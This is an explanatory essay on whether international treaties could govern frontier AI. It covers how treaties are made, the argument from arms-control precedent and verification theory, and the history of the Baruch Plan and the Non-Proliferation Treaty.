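# The feasibility of international treaties for fast-moving technologies

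## How an international treaty is made and what "feasible" means

An international treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments have used treaties to cap nuclear arsenals, ban chemical and biological weapons, and phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the 2020s, researchers, campaigners and some political leaders began to call for a similar agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The usual doubt about such proposals is that AI systems can change a great deal in a year, while states often need many years to agree on a treaty and bring it into effect.

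The proposals rely on a few technical terms. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion essay from June 2026, is one of several calls to prohibit its development. In recent statements by the American and Chinese governments, however, the phrase can refer to AI of any kind. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

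### The stages of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. A "protocol" or an exchange of letters can therefore bind a state as firmly as a "convention".

The process starts when enough governments come to see a problem as one they must handle together. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists about how this happens in arms control, and studied ten treaties in detail. Bennett picked the ten partly for their wide membership and good compliance, so the study is a better guide to how treaties succeed than to why others fail. Nearly all the successful efforts followed a disaster or the threat of one. Relations between the main powers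 also had to be good enough to allow talks, and these can worsen suddenly. Interviewees recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned discussions of a ban on anti-satellite weapons because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An approaching election in a leading country can also cause delays. Government scientists often work on definitions and inspection methods long before anyone expects talks, so diplomats can move quickly once the politics allow it.

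Formal negotiation follows no standard procedure. Delegations do most of the drafting in small groups, at the pace of the slowest participant. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for arms control talks, decides by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto. Bennett's interviewees described states blocking one subject to win concessions on another. Governments also have to settle their positions among ministries that may disagree. Meanwhile, diplomats change jobs, and their successors sometimes don't know why their country objected to a clause.

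Bennett concludes that shorter negotiations generally succeed more often, mainly because they leave less time for outside events to disrupt them. States that already agree also finish sooner, which probably explains part of the pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a large exception, since it took many years to negotiate and is perhaps the most successful existing arms control treaty.

Once the delegates have adopted a final text, states begin to sign it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), treaties between many states usually provide for "simple" signature. A state that signs this way does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. "Definitive" signature, which binds a state at once, is common only in treaties between two states.

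Ratification follows a simple signature and is a state's formal consent to be bound. It takes effect when the state deposits a signed document with the treaty's official custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession.

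In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour of a treaty. The Senate committee that first examines the treaty may decline to act, in which case the text stays with the committee from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*. Even after a favourable vote, many agreements contain provisions that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a further law, as the same service's *International Law and Agreements* explains.

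A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, once the conditions in its text have been met. A common condition is a minimum number of ratifications, such as the sixty required by the statute of the International Criminal Court. Other treaties require ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state on an annexed list, and it has never entered into force. If a text sets no condition, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must consent. States set strict conditions because a state that accepts burdensome limits wants its rivals under the same limits, but these conditions also give the last state to ratify a great deal of power. Some treaties reduce this problem by letting willing states apply the rules provisionally, though a state can stop doing so whenever it likes unless the treaty provides otherwise.

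One delayed ratification can keep a treaty from taking effect, even if no state breaks a rule. In a hypothetical case, thirty states negotiate a limit on a type of laboratory machine. The treaty needs twenty ratifications, including those of the two countries that build the machines. Within two years, twenty-five states have ratified it, including one of the builders. In the other, a new government has taken office and the treaty is still in a legislative committee, so it does not yet bind any state.

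A treaty with inspections also needs staff, equipment and a budget. In Bennett's interviews, verification (checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement) emerged as perhaps the hardest single element to negotiate and put into practice. The systems for it can take decades to establish, but they can start operating before the treaty enters into force. The test-ban treaty's worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions already works, and the United States helps pay for it without having ratified the treaty.

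From then on the parties have to keep the treaty current and deal with violations. An amendment normally needs its own ratification and may bind only the states that accept it. Some treaties speed this up by letting a change take effect after a set period unless a party objects. Several of Bennett's interviewees knew of states that were steadily breaking treaties with inspection systems, and other governments do not always think it wise to confront the violators.

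A party can also leave. Some treaties set a notice period. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state must show that the treaty allows it and then give at least twelve months' notice. Even large powers sometimes withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* lists three American withdrawals from arms control treaties since 2000: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

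### Other forms of agreement

In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states, but in US law it means only an agreement that goes to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), treaties in this narrow sense have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. The rest are executive agreements, which the President concludes on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers. Under international law, they bind the United States just as treaties approved by the Senate do.

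The United States and another government can legally bind themselves on the day they sign an agreement, if they use definitive signature and the United States acts by executive agreement. Even so, American courts have not settled whether agreements on some subjects must go to the Senate, and an agreement that restricted what private AI companies may build would probably need new legislation either way.

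A political declaration records what governments intend without creating legal obligations. Much of its appeal is that it needs hardly any procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that such instruments offer flexibility where legal rights and duties are unnecessary. Governments use them for serious matters. The service's examples include a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI and a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026.

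A more recent declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", appeared in September 2026, signed by 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. The Tribune notes that neither the United States nor China signed. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that those two governments agreed instead to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. Neither the declaration nor the agreement between the two governments limits what anyone may build.

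States can also restrain themselves without a joint document. In a parallel unilateral pledge, each government announces its own limit and expects the other to do the same. Governments can make or drop such pledges quickly. President George W. Bush at first planned to cut American nuclear forces this way, and agreed to put the cuts into a treaty only because Russia insisted on one.

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, usually for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Like a permanent ban, it can take the form of a treaty obligation, a line in a declaration or one country's pledge. People who call for "a pause" on frontier AI have therefore not yet said how binding it would be or how long it would take to arrange.

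A framework convention sets out general duties first, and states fill in the details through later protocols. This partly avoids the tradeoff between agreeing on a treaty quickly and giving it detailed content. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form for AI. They also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and want the first text to contain firm obligations wherever states already agree. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a binding framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

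### Three senses of "feasible"

"Feasible" has at least three meanings in the debate over AI treaties, so two people can disagree about whether a treaty is feasible and both be right.

A treaty is feasible in the first sense if compliance can be checked by technical means, so that a party that cheats runs a good risk of being caught. Martin and Kelly (2026) defend this kind of feasibility in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, one common objection to a treaty fails, though governments may still not want one.

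Political acceptability, the second sense of "feasible", means that the necessary governments will consent to a treaty and keep consenting. A companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Such an argument can show that governments have good reason to accept limits, but not that they will, and for now the prospects look discouraging. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek republication of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees very little hope at present of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development, but considers a new international body that sets AI standards realistic in the near term.

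The first two senses can conflict. Intrusive inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they also expose military and commercial secrets, so making a treaty easier to verify can make it less acceptable. Bennett found that negotiators agree on a text more easily when they leave out verification, but that the resulting treaty restrains states less.

In the third sense, a treaty is feasible if it can take effect before the thing it was meant to prevent happens. The treaty on laboratory machines may well have been feasible in the first sense, since inspectors can count machines. Twenty-five governments had accepted it, and if the last builder ratifies after ten years, it will have been feasible in the second sense too, but it may be useless by then. A past treaty that eventually worked is good evidence that states can agree, but weaker evidence that they can agree by a given date.

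### What makes a technology fast-moving

The relevant measure of a technology's speed for treaty-making is how much its capabilities change during one negotiation. If talks last $T$ years and the capability that the treaty is meant to limit doubles every $d$ years, that capability grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ by the time the talks end. In a four-year negotiation, a capability that doubles every four years grows twofold, which a careful drafter can allow for. One that doubles every six months grows 256-fold, and the final text covers a technology that hardly resembles the one the delegates first discussed.

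Real technologies are less regular than that, and growth is not the only problem. In the 1970s, diplomats informally discussed several limits on space weapons. According to Bennett, these ideas were obsolete by the 1980s because civilian and military uses of space technology had become too entangled for them to work. Definitions can also become outdated. In a 2024 footnote defining "advanced AI", Villalobos and Maas gave Claude Opus and AlphaFold as examples. That was reasonable in a footnote, but a treaty that had listed the systems it covered by name would have needed amending almost at once.

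Speed in this sense depends on how long the talks take. Two governments that agree on terms in a few months can keep up with a technology that could change too fast for a worldwide conference lasting a decade.

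## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

States have concluded treaties on dangerous technologies, and some of those treaties worked. People who make the argument from precedent infer that a treaty on frontier AI is feasible too. They usually put this in a sentence or two, which leaves out most of the reasoning. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The historical premise: states, including rivals, have restrained harmful technologies by agreement.
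2. The conditions premise: the conditions that made this possible hold for the new technology, or governments can create them.
3. The timing premise: states can reach and apply an agreement before the technology gets to the point they want to prevent.
4. The durability premise: once the agreement is in force, states can keep it up against cheating, technical change and the technology itself.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who is certain of the historical premise, and gives each of the others an 80 percent chance if the ones before it hold, should be only about 51 percent confident that all four are true. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could be true, since a treaty with no useful precedent might still work.

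### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, makes a modest version of the argument. Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and the talk presents a draft treaty to halt it. Scher answers people who think the whole idea is crazy by citing the American-Soviet nuclear agreements, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals (CFCs). Scher claims only that the things in the draft "have been done before to some extent", and warns listeners not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy.

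Scher also lists differences between the precedents and AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. A more capable AI system is both more useful and more dangerous. People widely agree that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are dangerous, but not that AI is. The AI industry is also much bigger. Scher compares a CFC market of about \$10 billion with the \$4 trillion stock-market value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Those figures measure different things, and Scher's rough guess is that the gap is about thirtyfold, but a better comparison is unlikely to make the CFC market the larger one. One difference favours a treaty. A superintelligence that nobody can control would also destroy the country that built it, so having one may be no advantage.

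*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies more on past treaties. It treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each with its own inspection agency, as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules.

Other supporters think a shared goal matters more than technical detail. They argue that governments that agree on what to prevent will work out the rules in negotiation, as they did in a long series of nuclear treaties. Without a shared goal, they say, governments produce something like the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty, which governments called for in 2021 with no common idea of what it should do. This is a fair reply to people who say talks can't start until someone knows exactly what to limit and how. But the nuclear history also shows that a shared goal is not enough. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy (the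 Baruch Plan), and the Soviet Union answered with a plan that had the same stated aim. The two countries disagreed about the means and took another 22 years to reach the NPT.

The doubters mostly attack the conditions and timing premises. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) calls the history of arms control "an inadequate model for the future" and quotes reasons from a report by the AI developer Anthropic. According to the report, developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, the inputs to training have many other uses, whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead, and earlier inspection systems took decades to build. Goldstein's own objection is that China is unlikely to take part, though Goldstein still seems to prefer trying against steep odds to doing nothing.

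The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, questions the historical premise. It argues that the United States is so keen to protect the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped complying. If so, some supposed successes restrained mainly one side. Judging whether an agreement succeeded therefore requires checking what each party did after signing it.

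### Proof, success rate and design

A precedent can prove that something is possible, help estimate how often similar efforts succeed, or provide a design to copy. These uses need different evidence, and people on both sides of the debate tend to shift between them.

One case is enough to prove that something is possible. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. This disproves the claim that rival powers never accept inspectors at missile factories. The case need not resemble AI much, because it only has to contradict a claim about what states never do. But it doesn't show that states can prevent a technology from being created, because those missiles already existed, as did nuclear weapons when states negotiated the NPT. *An International Agreement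 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later MIRI draft, acknowledges that the NPT contains an existing threat, while an AI agreement would have to stop one from coming into existence.

Precedents can also be useful when they don't closely resemble the new case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them draw concepts or warnings about what not to do from it, or use it as encouragement to discuss radical proposals. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and China might see some AI proposals the same way. Hatz also reports the obvious weakness of such lessons, that nuclear history happened only once.

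Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Suppose governments have made forty serious attempts to limit a technology, and ten succeeded. The true rate is 25 percent, but a writer who remembers nine of the successes and only six of the failures will put it at nine in fifteen, or 60 percent. Arms control is very prone to this selection bias because a failed negotiation leaves no treaty to cite. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes the failed American-Soviet talks on a missile freeze in 1964 and several failed attempts between the world wars to limit armies and air forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Even a careful count omits negotiations that diplomats never began because the prospects looked hopeless. Bennett's ten treaties can't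 be used to calculate a success rate because they were picked partly for good compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid the problem by studying all 24 types of weapon that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. They checked their list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out technologies such as microprocessors, which are only components of weapons. Most of these would have supported their theory, but states had little reason to limit them, so the absence of a treaty would have proved nothing.

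Selection can also mislead in the other direction. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, covered cases beyond the familiar US-Russian ones and found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. The rate also depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Treaties on trade and finance have the best record of achieving their intended effects, but a halt to AI training has little in common with a tariff agreement.

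The third use of precedent is as a model for designing treaty provisions. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives precedents for its provisions article by article. Next to its limits on AI training, it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships that each navy had to scrap, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Such a precedent shows that states once accepted a similar clause, but the clause may not have the same effect in another treaty.

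Earlier treaties don't provide a model for every part of an AI treaty. The NPT's negotiators could assign inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957, while MIRI's draft has to set up a new agency. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed the termination clauses of well-known arms and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, so governments that wanted to pause AI only until it was safe would have to write such a clause without a model.

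### Why openness can be dangerous

A precedent is relevant to AI if it resembles AI in the respects that decided its outcome. Six factors are worth testing: the technology's military value, the number of producers, how visible production is, how much civilians use the technology, whether substitutes exist, and whether all the main parties gain from restraint. The theory is most developed for visibility and civilian use.

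Coe and Vaynman ask why the world spent about \$2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016 when rivals could in principle have settled their disputes on the same terms without paying for the weapons. The lack of agreements is usually explained by each side's fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like, but that states refuse because the inspectors would also see other things.

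In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. The first state will keep an agreement if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

Here $k$ is the cost of an attempt to arm, $\lambda$ is the chance it succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. $G$ is what the cheater gains by being armed, compared with the punishment for cheating. $S$ is the total benefit of having the agreement, which the watching state can use as a reward for compliance, and $\delta$ is the weight both sides give to the future. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. The faster or more decisive a secret effort could be, the higher $\tau$ has to be.

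Inspections raise $\tau$, but they also reveal the rival's weaknesses to the inspecting state. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is less than the level that would prompt an attack. Without that danger, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect inspections.

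Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

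Between the world wars, governments limited large warships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting British promises of protection.

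Governments can sometimes create the conditions for a deal. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The second round succeeded with a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gates was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors, trusted third-party inspectors and more open societies to make agreements easier in general.

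Vaynman and Volpe explain why the problem is so much worse for some technologies. They ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals more secrets. Their cases fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
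|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

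Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group a "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites as a warning that a treaty without credible verification may add little security. Five technologies is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Explanations also differ for the long-range missile agreements of the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that the superpowers had moved their missiles into silos, which look nothing like civilian launch pads.

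A technology can also move into the dead zone quickly. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses and analysts could tell the military ones from the rest, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could restrict weapons in orbit without inspections. By 1978, spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove it was harmless. Space technology was easy to limit for about thirteen years. This is a problem for arguments that rely on the timing premise, because the conditions for agreement may disappear while diplomats are still negotiating.

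### AI against the six tests

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect controls on military AI to fail. They suggest that governments restrict how states behave with AI but not its development. As they acknowledge, other states can then respond only after the damage is done, which would be too late if the damage were human extinction. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is just as pessimistic. It compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and gives AI the worst rating on every one. How far these verdicts apply to a treaty depends on what it would limit. "AI" in general includes a phone's camera software, while most proposals concern a small number of very large training runs.

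The pessimists are right about military value. Goldstein reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model that could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, and that by June the company reportedly had engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations. The NPT shows that states can agree to a treaty on a technology with great military value, but it let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. CFCs are an even weaker precedent because they had no comparable military value.

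AI looks most like a controllable technology in its number of producers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates barriers to entry as low, which is true of using or adapting an existing model but not of making the most advanced chips. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories in the world make the essential component of nearly all AI chips. If that is right, inspectors would have fewer places to watch than under almost any arms control treaty. But AI developers are private companies, so governments would have to regulate their own industries to keep their promises to each other.

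AI development is only partly visible. Software is easy to hide, but a data centre is a large building with a large power supply. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 draws as much as a town. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for an international agreement limit the compute used in training, partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Anthropic's remark about hidden training runs is compatible with this, since satellite images can show the building but not what the chips inside are calculating. The analogy with uranium is also imperfect because, as Hatz notes, chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it.

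The most discouraging test is civilian use, because the model that helps a company write software can help an army do the same. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) proposes measures to make civilian and military uses of general-purpose models easier to tell apart, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued more broadly that research can change some of the conditions on which arms control depends. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but argues that superintelligence is different because building it would need the very largest data centres and no economy or army depends on it yet. That was easier to believe in January 2025 than it is now. Goldstein describes frontier models arriving every four months on average, one of the leading developers has engineers inside an intelligence agency, and the next step towards superintelligence may look just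 like the next commercial product.

Coe and Vaynman mention a blunter solution in a footnote. Between the wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies might well have been able to check such a ban, but the civilian economy would have had to do without lorries and tractors. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach to AI. It would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ operations (individual calculations), whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish a military model from a civilian one. The limit is a tenth of the level at which European Union law treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The main difficulty with civilian use would then be how much of it the treaty gave up, which would be a great deal.

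Substitutes can help or hurt a treaty. Replacements for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol, and existing or specialised AI systems could do some of the work that people expect from future ones. MIRI's draft allows exceptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a country that hopes a superintelligence will transform its economy will not regard a good medical model as a substitute. States may also find other ways to get what a treaty denies them. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships, but states continued to arm in other ways. A developer who can't use more chips can look for better algorithms, so Scher would also ban much AI research, but concedes that such a ban looks hard to verify.

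Shared gains probably matter most, since governments that badly want a treaty will accept more risk and expense to get one. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates the choice with a game between two states. If both refrain from building superintelligence, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that refrains alone gets 0. If the other state refrains with probability $p$, refraining has an expected payoff of $10p$ and racing has one of $2p+(1-p)$. Refraining is therefore better whenever $p$ is above one in nine, so even rather poor inspections might give a state enough confidence to refrain.

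The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2. A government that expected to control its superintelligence might value winning at 12, and it would then do better to race whatever its rival did. *The Manhattan Trap* itself describes a case in which an American government is 90 percent sure of keeping control but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence if the United States doesn't. That government would accept the 10 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid the 20 percent one.

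Governments that see a shared gain can still fail to agree because each holds out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. According to a summary by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that domestic uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. Hatz summarises a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which found that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

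## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

The NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons, and nearly all its other members have kept their promise not to acquire any. It is an obvious precedent for a limit on AI, because nuclear weapons were also new and powerful, and hostile governments were racing to build them. But the NPT was the second attempt to control nuclear weapons. The first, which would have bound the country in the lead, failed within a year.

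### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets cooperated more readily than the Americans had expected. But they insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States.

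A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, then worked out an American proposal. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied its main idea. An international authority would own and control the facilities and materials that a country needs to make nuclear weapons, and would develop peaceful atomic energy itself. The committee relied on this ownership more than on inspections, and it left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

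President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch added penalties to it. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. Los Alamos National Laboratory also credits Baruch with making inspections of nuclear sites mandatory.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to eliminate its bombs, but only after the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each plan put the first big risk on the other side. The Soviet Union would have given up its bomb project under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, and the United States would have destroyed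 its bombs under Gromyko's without knowing whether the Soviet Union was making some.

Neither side compromised. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans, who were bringing their troops home from Europe while Soviet troops stayed, refused to give up the bomb before the controls worked. On 31 December the commission voted on the plan, and the Soviet Union abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

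The Department of Energy's account suggests that the chance of an agreement ended long before the Soviet nuclear test, if it ever existed. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post that applies the story to superintelligence, instead treats the test as the end of that chance. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the plan's failure "overdetermined". The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and trust between them had been declining since early 1945, so a compromise on the veto would probably not have been enough.

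Zaidi and Dafoe do find some encouragement in the episode, because influential people in a country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made seriously considered giving it up, and a proposal that would normally have looked naive became official policy. But some of the support was cynical, and by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had in the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that historians know far less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

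### The bargain of 1968

The next attempt left the existing arsenals alone. On 4 December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution, asking the nuclear powers not to give their weapons to other countries and other countries not to acquire any. The superpowers took almost four more years to propose draft treaties. They disagreed mainly over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States eventually dropped the plan.

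In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because several European countries wanted to keep their own inspection system. They filled the gap in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. A photograph in Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) shows the American ambassador signing in Moscow beside the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan 22 years earlier.

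The treaty could enter into force only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, more than eight years after the Irish resolution and almost 25 years after the first atomic explosion. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

The treaty counts a state as a nuclear power if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which gives five states a special status. These five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of them resented these terms. Argentina spoke of "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

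The unequal terms also made the treaty easier to conclude, since the countries with the most to lose hardly had to change anything. France and China, two of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, did not join until 1992. The treaty worked reasonably well without them for its first 22 years, but a halt to frontier AI development could not work for that long without China.

The non-nuclear states had one means of pressure, which was to refuse to extend the treaty when its initial 25-year term ended. In 1995 the members extended it permanently, so states that think the nuclear powers are neglecting disarmament no longer have that option.

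### Safeguards and the Iraqi programme

Every non-nuclear member must make an agreement with the IAEA and admit its inspectors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says that governments had never before voluntarily accepted this much control by an international body, and that they did so because they believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war.

The original safeguards worked rather like a financial audit. A government declared its nuclear material, and inspectors used measurements, seals and cameras to check that none of it had gone missing. Inspectors learned little this way about material or equipment that a government never declared.

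Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors in, but it secretly built equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at a site the inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council forced it to give them wider access. The treaty's own procedures might not have exposed the programme for years.

In 1997, six years after the discovery and 27 years after the treaty entered into force, the IAEA adopted a remedy, the Additional Protocol. It binds only the states that agree to it. Those states must declare much more of their nuclear industry and allow inspectors to take environmental samples and visit places outside the declared sites at short notice.

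### How much of the restraint came from the treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nobody knows how good Kennedy's forecast was. He was describing what he feared would happen if governments did nothing, at a time when he wanted support for a nuclear test ban. Supporters of the NPT nonetheless often credit the treaty with the difference between his forecast and the actual number.

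The dates when countries first built the bomb are better evidence. Six countries had built it by the time the treaty opened for signature, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. That is about one every four years. Only four more (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) built it in the next 58 years, or about one every fourteen years, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. Some of this slowdown would probably have happened without the treaty, because the countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories had gone first.

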